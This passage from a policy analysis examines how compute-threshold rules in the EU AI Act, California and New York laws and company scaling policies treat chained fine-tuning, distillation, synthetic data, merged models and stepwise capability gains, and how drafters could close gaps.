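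That reading works in this example only because the last addition was larger than the first. If each company instead added 30 percent of the first model's compute, the total would pass 10^25 with the third modifier, but no company would have added a third of the compute of either the first model or the version it modified. To cover every such chain, a rule has to fix the starting point and add the modifications together. It would then seem unfair to give the duties to a company that added 1 percent merely because it came last. A minimum contribution for each modifier would solve that problem but let very long chains of small changes escape.

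The Commission wrote in July 2025 that few modifications might meet its test, and called the test primarily forward-looking. Cursor's work suggests that commercial modifiers have since reached that scale. Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, and Cursor reports that 85 percent of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into additional training. If the other 15 percent is Moonshot's original training, Cursor added more than five times the compute used to train the base model.

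A rough calculation suggests that the total also passes the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. At that ratio, any base model trained with more than 1.5 × 10^24 operations would bring the total above it. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so by the standard formula Moonshot would have reached that figure after about eight trillion tokens, half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. For the total to pass 10^26, the base model would need more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Even then, Cursor's own share would be about 8.5 × 10^25, and the California and New York definitions, which count what one developer has used, might cover neither company.

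The chain also involved a third company, Fireworks AI. According to a Moonshot statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2026), Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform under an authorized commercial partnership.

### SB 1047's rule for models already covered

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed compute threshold for modifications. A developer who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Smaller fine-tuning runs would generally have produced a "covered model derivative", which the bill treated as a version of the original. The compute threshold was 30 percent of the training compute of a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the Commission's one-third, but only 10 percent for a model trained with 3 × 10^26.

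The rule applied only if the starting model was already covered, which required more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. In the example, B's continued pretraining uses exactly 3 × 10^25 operations, but the rule would not apply because A is not a covered model. The rule would not apply to C for the same reason. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, a company could have started with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, added the same amount again, and stayed outside the law despite using nearly double the threshold. A regulator could have replied that the finished model was "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, the bill's other test, but the separate rule for fine-tuning made that harder to argue.

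The rule was better suited to deciding when a change to a regulated model produced a new model with its own duties. A drafter could use it for that purpose and use a running total to determine when the chain first became subject to regulation.

The table applies each rule to three chains that start at 6 × 10^25 operations and finish above 10^26. Except in rows limited to one developer, each rule is assumed to count compute from every company involved. The one-third rows show whether the last company becomes the provider if a new outside company carries out each step.

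| Rule | A, B and C | Four additions of just under 15% | Two companies each adding 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of all compute | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Running total of one developer's compute | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 15%, each addition against the model before it | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 15%, all additions against the first model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
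| One third, each addition against the model before it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| One third, each addition against the first model | Not covered, since C adds exactly a third | Not covered | Covered |
| One third, all additions against the first model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 1047's fine-tuning rule | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Changing the threshold from 15 percent to a third makes less difference than changing what the rule adds together. With either threshold, the rule covers all three chains if it adds up every modification and compares the total with the first model.

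### Ordinary reasons for training in stages

Companies have good reasons, unrelated to regulation, to train in stages. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidates on coding knowledge and considering how well each would run for customers. Continuing an existing model also saved Cursor the cost of repeating general pretraining.

A fall in training compute can also have ordinary causes. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It attributes the fall to a change in the relative value of pretraining and post-training (everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning).

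Until recently, most language models were trained with about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed techniques for reasoning models that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If a model used 100 units of compute for pretraining and one for post-training, tripling post-training would take two more units and tripling pretraining would take 200 more, so any company would scale up post-training first.

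OpenAI was also in a hurry. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting something called GPT-5 since 2023. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as "a big disaster". Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more time, data and experiments than OpenAI could spare. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still rising, from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the smaller final run does not mean OpenAI was doing less work.

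The same shift can take a model below a threshold without any splitting. In Epoch AI's illustration, better post-training lets a company cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and keep the same performance, with $2 million of post-training in both cases. At the 2024 chip prices that Heim and Koessler used, the totals of $202 million and $22 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 and 3.1 × 10^25 operations. The cheaper model would be well below 10^26 even if the company counted every operation, so no aggregation rule would help.

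Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1 percent of pretraining would match it in eight months, after which further increases would be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

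The few published figures suggest that the later stages of training now take a larger share of compute, though the figures come from different kinds of model. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B took about 1 percent of the pretraining compute, and that post-training took about 20 percent of the total for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Cursor's figure for Composer 2.5 is 85 percent, but it appears to include continued pretraining, and Cursor was specializing another developer's model.

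This matters for the percentage rules because their designers assumed that later stages would usually be small. DeepSeek's later stage used 20 percent of the total compute, which equals 25 percent of the compute that came before it, so the 15 percent rule would count it. If an outside company had done the same work, it would have turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, but it would not be the provider of the result under the Commission's test because a quarter of the original compute is too little.

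## Distillation, synthetic data and merged models

When each training run in a chain starts from the previous model's weights, a regulator with the right records can add up the compute behind the final model. Distillation transfers capability without the weights. In the running example, the company used 8 × 10^24 operations to train the small model D on the outputs of C, which took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train. Whether a 10^26 threshold covers D depends on how much of C's compute the rule attributes to D.

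### How a student learns from a teacher

At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose a teacher model is given "She poured the tea into a" and assigns "cup" 70 percent, "mug" 20 percent and "pot" 5 percent, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. A developer can pass this knowledge to a student model in two ways.

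One way is to have both models read the same text and adjust the student's weights until its probabilities approach the teacher's. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, training reduces

−Σ p log q

summed over the whole vocabulary. The sum is smallest when q equals p for every token. Ordinary training uses the same formula but sets p to 1 for the token that actually came next and to 0 for all the others, so the student learns that "cup" was right and nothing about "mug". Researchers call the teacher's full set of probabilities soft labels. They carry more information per token than plain text does.

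The other way is to have the teacher write text, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. The developer discards the bad examples and trains the student on the rest, as if people had written them. Each token is one draw from the teacher's probabilities, so it carries less information than a soft label. But anyone who can send the teacher questions can collect its answers, whereas soft labels normally require access to its raw output. This method also produces synthetic data, and some rules treat distillation and synthetic data differently.

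Running the teacher also takes compute, and the amount depends heavily on the method. Suppose C uses 5 × 10^11 parameters for each token and D uses 10^11. By the standard formula, D's 8 × 10^24 operations are enough to train on about 1.3 × 10^13 tokens. A forward pass through C takes about 10^12 operations per token, so producing soft labels for all of that text would take 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than training D. If C only wrote a tenth of the text, that would take 1.3 × 10^24.

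### How much compute distillation saves

Pistillo and Villalobos collected published figures on the savings from distillation and two related reinforcement learning techniques. In kickstarting, trained agents guide a new one, which may end up outperforming them. In reincarnation, a developer reuses earlier agents to train a new one quickly. All the results date from before 2025.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Result |
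|---|---|---|
| Kickstarting, 2018 | Training steps needed to match an agent trained from scratch | 9.58 times fewer |
| DistilBERT, 2019 | Size of student and teacher | 40 percent smaller |
| TinyBERT, 2019 | Size of student and teacher | 7.5 times smaller |
| Reincarnation, 2022 | Compute needed to match an earlier agent, or to surpass it | 10 to 15 times less, or 2 to 5 times less |
| MiniLLM, 2023 | Compute needed to match models trained without distillation | 60 percent less |
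| Orca, 2023 | Compute of the student and of ChatGPT, one of its teachers | 10 times less |
| MiniMA, 2023 | Compute of the student and of its teacher, Llama 2 7B | 50 times less |

From these they conclude that a developer can match or even beat a teacher with as little as about a tenth of the compute. The table does not support that for language models. Four of the seven results show only that the student was smaller or cheaper than its teacher, which is true of any small model, however poor. A better measure of the saving divides what Pistillo and Villalobos call adjusted compute, the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch, by the compute actually used. For MiniLLM, the only language model in the table tested this way, the saving is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 times.

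At that rate, D would be as good as a model trained from scratch with 2 × 10^25 operations. Even a tenfold saving would make it equivalent to one trained with 8 × 10^25, which is below both the threshold and C. The student models in these experiments were also small (Orca has 13 billion parameters), so the figures are a weak guide to what a developer would save at D's scale.

Students tend to come closest to larger models on narrow tasks. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80 percent of them correctly. Specialized training on good synthetic data raised a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent of its original training compute, and a model with 125 million parameters reached 63 percent. Erben and colleagues add that small models still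 seem unable to reason flexibly across different subjects. They cite 2025 research that found a marked improvement in reasoning on a wider range of tests at around 1.6 billion parameters.

If a rule is meant to identify the most advanced general models, missing a student model that falls short in most subjects matters little. It matters more if the regulator is worried about one dangerous skill, because a developer can train the student specifically in that skill.

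### Counting synthetic data

Synthetic data requires compute to train the model that writes it, run that model, and train the student on the result. Human writing requires compute only for training the student. Erben and colleagues don't count the first two uses when the data is reusable, despite the wording of Recital 111. They point out that the compute needed for a usable example varies widely, since a developer might keep the best of ten answers or the best of a hundred.

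That is difficult for an outsider, but the company that made the data can count every token its model wrote. The European Commission counts tokens this way, including those in discarded answers. Suppose C writes a tenth of D's training text, and the company keeps one of every three drafts. Running C then takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, which raises D's total from 8 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, over the EU threshold.

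The Commission's wording counts discarded samples but exempts "experiments in synthetic data generation that fail and whose results are discarded". Suppose the company has C write its drafts in three batches and uses only the last. The first two batches could be either discarded samples or failed experiments. A drafter could settle the question by counting every batch the company made with the same model for the same purpose.

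The other gap is the exemption for publicly accessible synthetic data. Outsiders may not recognize such data as synthetic, but a company that publishes its own knows how it was made. Publishing would give competitors a free training set, which should discourage most companies, but the exemption would be safer if it covered only data published by others.

Reusing synthetic data is less of a problem. If the company trains five students on C's text, the Commission's rule appears to add all the compute used to generate that text to each student's total, so sharing the data does not reduce it.

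### Competing rules for students

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two rules. Under the first, every student model of a teacher above the compute threshold is subject to the same requirements as the teacher, however little compute its own training used. Under the second, the threshold falls by the factor by which distillation reduces training compute. A tenfold reduction would lower it to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

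The rules catch different models. The second rule covers a student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations on the outputs of B, but the first does not, because B's total of 9 × 10^25 is below the threshold. Only the first rule covers D, since its teacher is above 10^26 but its own 8 × 10^24 operations are below even the reduced threshold. The second rule also raises the question of how much distillation it takes to lower the threshold. If any amount is enough, a company that takes 1 percent of its training text from another model faces a threshold ten times lower than a competitor that takes none.

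A regulator could instead add the teacher's training compute to the student's. The EU's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, but the Commission counts only the compute used to run the teacher. When a model is built from existing weights, by contrast, the compute used to train those weights counts toward its total. If the company made D by cutting C down to a fifth of its size and training what remained, D's total would start at 1.1 × 10^26. Training D from scratch on C's text gives a total of about 10^25. Two models of the same size, both made from C, could therefore differ more than tenfold in their official compute.

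Erben and colleagues would also exclude the teacher's training if the developer finished it before training the student. If the two models train together and improve each other, the researchers would count the training of both. They also count the compute used to run the teacher when it produces soft labels, but not when it produces reusable text, because they say soft labels depend on the model in training. That is true when the teacher marks answers the student writes, but when a finished teacher labels a fixed set of texts, the company can store the labels and reuse them for any student with the same vocabulary. By the study's own test of reusability, the compute for those labels should be excluded too. The annex lists distillation among the questions that still need "specialised consideration".

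New York came closest to enacting a distillation rule. The original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. According to a client alert on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, it also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The Act defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million condition. The New York State Senate's text of the amended definition does not mention distillation.

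The clause sensibly avoided the need to work out what share of a teacher's compute belonged to a student, and its $5 million minimum left out small projects. But it would probably have missed D. The New York State Senate's text of the original act measured cost by average cloud prices at the start of training. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, D cost about $5.6 million, enough to qualify, but its teacher, C, cost only about $77 million, too little to be covered. As chip prices fell, the clause would have missed more students each year. A developer could also have argued that a weaker student did not have "similar" capabilities.

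The table compares the rules for D, which is above the $5 million minimum but far below 10^26 on its own.

| Rule | Compute attributed to D | Is D covered? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York, as now worded | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Original RAISE Act | 8 × 10^24, about $5.6 million | No, because C cost less than $100 million |
| Every student of a teacher above 10^26 | Not needed | Yes |
| US threshold lowered to 10^25 for students | 8 × 10^24 | No |
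| Commission guidelines, 10^25 threshold | 9.3 × 10^24 if C wrote a tenth of the text, or 1.2 × 10^25 if it wrote three drafts; 2.1 × 10^25 with soft labels throughout | Only with soft labels or discarded drafts |
| JRC study, 10^25 threshold | 8 × 10^24 with text; 2.1 × 10^25 with soft labels | Only with soft labels |
| Teacher's training added, 10^26 threshold | At least 1.18 × 10^26 | Yes |

The last rule covers everything the third does, and also students of teachers just under the threshold. Its weakness is that it counts all of C's compute toward D. Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can work out a fairer share, because there is no reliable way to convert an improvement in the student into an amount of the teacher's compute. Dividing C's total among its students would be worse, since a company could shrink each share by training a few cheap students it never intended to use.

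### A teacher that never reaches the market

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that trains an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never launches it, and sells only a student below the threshold. Their rule for students applies whether or not the company releases the teacher, but they note that it depends on regulators checking for models that stay inside the company.

Under California and New York law, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model like C, even if it never releases it. According to Cooley, both states also require large frontier developers to send the regulator summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of frontier models, every three months unless the regulator agrees to another schedule. Running C to write training data for D looks like internal use, so the regulator should learn something about C's risks. But it might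 not learn that the company had used C to train D, and D would still need no transparency report. A smaller company would not have to send the summaries.

The original RAISE Act might have gone further, because its definition of "deploy" included using a frontier model, except to train or develop that same model. Running C to teach D could therefore have counted as deploying C, and the act barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments dropped that prohibition. They also gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could perhaps require large developers to name the teachers of their released models.

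A company could avoid a rule about teachers above the threshold by using several smaller ones. It might train four models with 5 × 10^25 operations each, in programming, biology, mathematics and law, and then teach one student from all four. Each teacher would stay below 10^26, although together they would take 2 × 10^26. The technique is plausible, since UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset for training models to give better answers, drew on 17 models. To cover the student, a rule would have to add the teachers' compute together, counting any shared training only once.

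### A teacher that belongs to someone else

A developer can also distill a rival's model by sending questions to its public service and training on the answers. The developer usually gets text, not soft labels, and may not know how much compute went into the teacher. The developer's own chip records don't show that compute, because it ran on the rival's chips. Many of the UltraFeedback models were closed, and their owners had not disclosed how much compute they took.

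The Commission's rule on synthetic data doesn't say who must generate it, so answers that a developer collects from a rival's model and keeps private seem to count. The developer knows from its bills how many tokens it bought but has to guess the size of the rival's model, the teacher. Generating a trillion tokens would take 2 × 10^23 operations if the teacher has 10^11 active parameters, and 2 × 10^24 if it has 10^12. Even the larger figure is a fifth of 10^25, so the guess rarely matters unless the developer's own model is already close to the threshold. Most of what the developer gains from the answers comes from the teacher's training, which the Commission doesn't count.

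The rule that covers every student of a large teacher would be harder to apply. Pistillo and Villalobos considered it manageable because, at the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organizations had trained a model above 10^25 operations and no known model had passed 10^26. But those are the organizations able to train a teacher, and far more can afford to train a student. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that distillation is cheap enough for the number to grow considerably, and note that a team of six made Orca. Without a minimum like New York's $5 million, the rule would cover a university group that trained a small model on a few thousand of a large teacher's answers.

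It would also be hard to say which models count as students. Much public text may come from models, and Erben and colleagues note that an auditor would struggle to identify such text in a dataset, let alone trace it to a particular model. A workable rule would cover only developers who deliberately collected more than a minimum amount of a model's outputs to train on. The rule could work even if these developers don't know the teacher's compute. New York's regulator must publish a list of the developers that file disclosure statements, so the rule could presume that a model from a company on that list is above the threshold unless the student's developer shows otherwise.

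NEPA case law gives little support for treating the two companies' work as one project. D depends on its teacher, but no single developer controls both, and nobody planned the teacher in order to produce D. In *Hammond*, the case about fuel for the Salt Lake City pipeline, the result depended on whether the pipeline could get fuel from another supplier. A developer that could choose among several teachers of similar quality could likewise argue that it did not need any particular one. If a regulator covers students of other companies' models, it has to do so because the student may be dangerous, not because the student's developer has split a project.

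### Merging models

Merging combines the weights of several models into one model of the same size, most simply by averaging each weight across the models. It generally works best when the models share an ancestor, because their weights still correspond to each other. Erben and colleagues distinguish two uses. A developer may average checkpoints from a single training run, which is common practice and takes almost no compute, or merge models trained on different data to combine their skills. Researchers sometimes call the result of the second use a model soup.

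This gives developers a way to split work in parallel instead of in sequence. Let E be the second model the company made from A, with 3.5 × 10^25 operations of continued pretraining for a different market. B's total is 9 × 10^25 and E's is 9.5 × 10^25, so neither reaches 10^26. If the company merges them, adding the two totals gives 1.85 × 10^26, but that counts A's training twice. The study would count a shared base once and add the separate training:

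6 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 + 3.5 × 10^25 = 1.25 × 10^26

The merged model is over the threshold. Under the same rule, a merge of checkpoints from one run has the compute of that run, with nothing added for the averaging.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that even this total overstates what merging achieves, because two merged models are usually weaker than one model trained sequentially with the same total compute. They worry that a strict rule could discourage a useful technique. But if only one branch counted, a company could train any number of others without adding to its total.

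The Commission requires providers to include the compute used to train all the weights that they combine, and does not mention a shared base. The natural reading is that the base's compute counts once, since the company performed those operations only once. The state laws are less clear. They add the compute for modifications to "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, but merging involves at least two models. The company could describe the merged model as B with a small modification and leave out E's 3.5 × 10^25 operations, which would bring the total back to 9 × 10^25. A drafter can prevent this by referring to every model whose weights contributed to the new one.

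### Models combined into a mixture of experts

A developer can also keep separately trained models intact inside a larger one. In a mixture of experts, a small component called a router selects which parts of the model, called experts, process each token. Developers usually train all the parts together from the start, but they can instead use existing models as the experts, add a router, and train the combined model further.

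Erben and colleagues ask whether ten models trained with 10^25 operations each, combined like this, count as 10^26. They recommend counting only the largest part, which gives 10^25, plus any training that follows. They compare the combined model to an ensemble, a set of separate models whose developer sends each question to the most suitable one or picks the best of their answers. They argue that an ensemble makes better use of its members' existing abilities and seldom creates new ones. On that view, ten individually harmless models are unlikely to be dangerous together.

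They admitted that the rule "could potentially enable 'hiding' FLOP" by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They kept it because it was practical and they had seen no evidence that developers did this or that it saved compute, but suggested that regulators reconsider the rule if someone exploited it.

This rule differs greatly from the one for merging. Suppose a company merges ten models with no common ancestor, each trained with 10^25 operations, and does negligible training afterward.

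| How the company joins them | JRC study | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the weights into one model | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Fuses separate models for text, images and other media | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Uses them as experts in one larger model | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Keeps them apart and sends each question to one | 10^25 for each model | Not mentioned; probably 10^25 for each model |

The Commission's figures in the first three rows follow from its rule on integrating existing weights. Under that rule, ten experts trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations each would total 9.9 × 10^25, almost ten times the EU threshold. Under the study's rule, they would stay just below the threshold.

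The analogy with an ensemble is reasonable if the ten models learned from similar data, because their knowledge then largely overlaps. It is much weaker if the company trained each model on a different tenth of a large dataset. The combined model would then draw on ten times as much text as any of its parts, which is close to what one large training run would have achieved. With a mixture, the company can also train the experts together after joining them, so that they adapt to each other in a way that separate models cannot.

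Splitting a model like this has a drawback for the developer. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, a model trained with 10^25 operations makes prediction errors about 41 percent larger than one trained with 10^26, since 10^0.15 is 1.41. Combining ten of the smaller models probably recovers only part of the difference. A company that wanted the best model for its money would therefore train a single one, but being able to count only a tenth of the compute gives it a reason to split. Applying the merging rule to mixtures would remove that reason, though it would overstate the compute behind a mixture whose parts had largely learned the same things.

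## Small capability steps and the choice of baseline

The rules for chains, students and merged models all count operations. A rule can also require developers to assess a model again once it is much more capable than an earlier one. This covers gains that don't appear in a compute total, such as those from a more efficient training method that a company finds through experiments it then discards. But developers can release one large improvement as several small ones. Whether that avoids a review depends on the baseline, the earlier model used for comparison.

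### Steps of 1.8 and a trigger of four

AI companies have used effective compute to measure such changes. It combines the amount of training compute with how efficiently the developer uses it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the company's voluntary safety rules, defines a K-fold increase as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what K times the training compute would have given the baseline model. A company that triples both its training compute and its training efficiency therefore raises effective compute ninefold.

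The scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, with its exponent of −0.15, turns this into a calculation:

K = (old loss ÷ new loss)^(1/0.15)

If the loss falls by about 8.4 percent, effective compute has increased 1.8-fold, however the developer achieved the reduction. A fourfold increase corresponds to a fall of about 19 percent.

Suppose a regulator reviews a model and requires a new review when a later model reaches four times the baseline's effective compute. The company then releases six more models, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before.

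| Release | Against the previous release | Against the last model reviewed | Against the first model reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.8: review | 5.8: review |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 10.5: review |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 18.9: review |
| 6 | 1.8 | 5.8: review | 34.0: review |

If the baseline moves to the newest model at every release, the company never needs another review, even though its sixth model is 34 times above the one the regulator examined. The 15 percent rule for further training failed in the same way when it compared each addition only with the previous model.

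If the baseline moves only when a review takes place, the third and sixth releases need one. However small the company makes its steps, any release that reaches four times the last model reviewed needs its own review. A twofold trigger would first apply at the second release. A sixfold trigger would first apply at the fourth, because the third reaches only 5.8 times the baseline.

If the baseline never moves, every release from the third onward triggers a review, even one that barely differs from a model the regulator has just examined. That is burdensome if the review is long, but it makes sense if the aim is to treat all models above a certain capability level alike.

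### What developers have promised

Anthropic (2023) first required evaluations of its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to allow for fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI and Google DeepMind's earlier policies also timed evaluations by multiples of effective compute or months of further training.

Anthropic's 2023 policy also called for a sixfold buffer between a model that passed its tests and the level of capability that would require stronger safeguards. With an evaluation at every fourfold increase, that leaves a 1.5-fold margin. If the baseline had moved at each release, four 1.8-fold increases would have used up the buffer without triggering an evaluation. Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged in its log of policy updates that it could not confidently measure such a buffer. It wrote that its evaluations in one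 domain were not designed to establish one, and that it relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions".

In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its teams less time for thorough tests. The old wording had also been unclear. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* asked whether the three months included training or began only afterward. If they began afterward, a model that takes many months to train could go untested until it was finished.

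Anthropic's 2025 policy used the baseline that works in the table, comparing each model with "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". The company began with a light preliminary assessment. A full assessment followed if automated tests in risky domains showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The company counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect. Its responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a full assessment in other cases. The officer could also set a limit below fourfold on further training if a model had only just passed.

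A critic in another LessWrong thread, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, objected that the company promised only to make the preliminary check "routinely" and should have committed to a full assessment at least every six months. This is a real gap, because a trigger that depends on a measurement does nothing until someone takes the measurement, so a rule also needs a deadline for taking it.

The fourfold figure is no longer in force. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed publicly. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model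 it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

The policy gives no number for "significantly", and the company makes the judgment. The baseline also depends on what counts as an analysis. A system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, can qualify. If each card contains a thorough assessment, the company has reviewed every step, but a card that mainly compares a model with its predecessor could move the baseline without anyone having looked at the accumulated change. A drafter can avoid this by letting only a full review move the baseline.

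The regular reports limit the problem because they are due on set dates, however a company divides up its capability gains. How much they help depends on the speed of progress. In an example in the 2026 policy, a year of ordinary progress triples both compute and efficiency, for a ninefold gain. At that rate, a model gains threefold in six months and fourfold in seven to eight months. Anthropic regards an 81-fold gain in a year as double that rate. A model would then gain ninefold in six months, while a fourfold trigger would apply in less than four. A rule based only on dates therefore allows larger unreviewed gains as progress speeds up. The 2025 rule used whichever trigger came first, so it did not have this weakness, at least for gains the company could measure.

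Anthropic has also used a fixed baseline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company explained that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it wanted. Comparing models with Opus 4.5 let it write the reports without first settling whether a model had crossed the threshold.

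These choices of wording matter outside the company because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes, such frameworks are a foundation for the California, New York and EU laws. California, for example, requires a transparency report for each "substantially modified" frontier model. A company that compared each version only with the last could make many changes without any of them counting as substantial.

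### Recognizing a new model from its behavior

A regulator could ask whether a model is still the same model instead of asking how much better it is. A recital of the EU AI Act notes that general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the recital contains no test for when that happens.

The act does define a "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems, as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The baseline is that assessment, not the previous version. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) explain why the definition does not carry over to general-purpose models. These models have no single intended purpose, and the researchers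 doubt that providers will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behavior. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also finds that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems is harder to identify.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the two models' capability profiles. Each profile has four scores, one for each domain in *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*: attention, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The researchers consider two ways to reduce the differences to one number. The L1 distance adds up the changes in all four scores, and the L∞ distance takes only the largest.

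Suppose a regulator treats a model as new when its distance from a baseline reaches 1, and a company improves its model three times, each time raising a different score by 0.4. The L1 distance from the original grows from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1.2, so the third version counts as new, but the L∞ distance stays at 0.4. The researchers recommend L1 because successive changes add up, provided they do not push the same score in opposite directions. If the regulator compares each version only with the one before, however, every step is 0.4 under either measure and no version counts as new.

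L1 also treats a loss of capability the same as a gain, so a compressed copy that is worse at everything could count as a new model. That may suit a rule about documentation, but a rule about danger would do better to add up only the increases.

The study's alternative is to compare individual answers. Its suggested measure, Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), corrects for the fact that two accurate models often agree simply because both are right:

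CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models answer 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right 64 percent of the time and would give the same wrong answer about 1.3 percent of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3 percent. If the two models actually agree on 90 percent of the questions, CAPA is about 0.71. The altered model would count as new if its score fell below a chosen level.

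The researchers' preferred version uses the probability a model gives to every option, not just its final answer, which creates a problem for a regulator. If a model gives the right option a probability of 80 percent on every question and divides the rest equally among the other options, the formula puts its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself at 65.3 percent as well, so an unchanged model scores 0. The regulator would have to compare the altered model's score with the original's score against itself, or use only final answers.

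Two models with the same profile may answer many questions differently. Conversely, a model that answers all the easier questions exactly as before but improves sharply at the next level of difficulty has a new profile, though its answers have changed little. Pacchiardi and colleagues favor profiles because general-purpose models do many things, and they accept that a model that improves at only a few tasks would not count as new. That is a serious omission for a safety review, since one of those tasks could be designing a pathogen. Tests of individual answers are easier to aim at a particular subject.

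The study sets no threshold for either measure, and the researchers consider that a policy choice. They hope regulators could avoid most of this testing by predicting the change from simpler quantities, such as the cost, compute or data used in a modification. To test this, they would apply one method at several strengths to a set of models and check whether those quantities predict how far the profiles move. Compute alone may predict poorly, because different kinds of fine-tuning can achieve the same change with very different amounts of compute.

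### Noise, ceilings and old test results

Small steps are easy to overlook and hard to measure. If a model answers 60 percent of 400 questions correctly, chance alone gives its score a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The difference between two such scores, treated as independent, has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so an improvement must reach nearly 7 points before a regulator can be 95 percent confident that it is real.

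A company could release a series of models that each gain 3 points, and a rule requiring a clear improvement over the previous release would never apply. Measured from the last model reviewed, the third release is 9 points ahead, well outside the noise. This baseline therefore counts the accumulated gain and makes it easier to detect. Using the same questions for both models or a longer test would reduce the noise, but a company making very small changes could still stay within it.

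A test's maximum score also limits how much gain it can show. If the baseline model scored 90 percent, no successor can gain more than 10 points, so a trigger set at a 15-point gain can never be met. Measuring the reduction in errors instead helps for a while, because a rise from 90 to 95 percent halves them, but eventually the regulator needs a harder test. The baseline model's old score can't be compared with scores on the new test, so someone has to run the baseline model again. A rule that measures from the last reviewed model should therefore require the developer to keep that model's weights.

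Retesting also matters because evaluators get better over time at drawing out what a model can do, for example by prompting it to reason in steps or by taking the best of several answers. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had used neither technique, but considered the risk of substantial underestimation low. An employee who had worked on the rewritten policy was more precise in the LessWrong thread about it, saying that the evaluations had significantly underestimated the models, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that this probably did not matter. If evaluators underestimate the old model and test the new one properly, the step looks larger than it is. If they test the old model properly and underestimate the new one, they can miss a real step.

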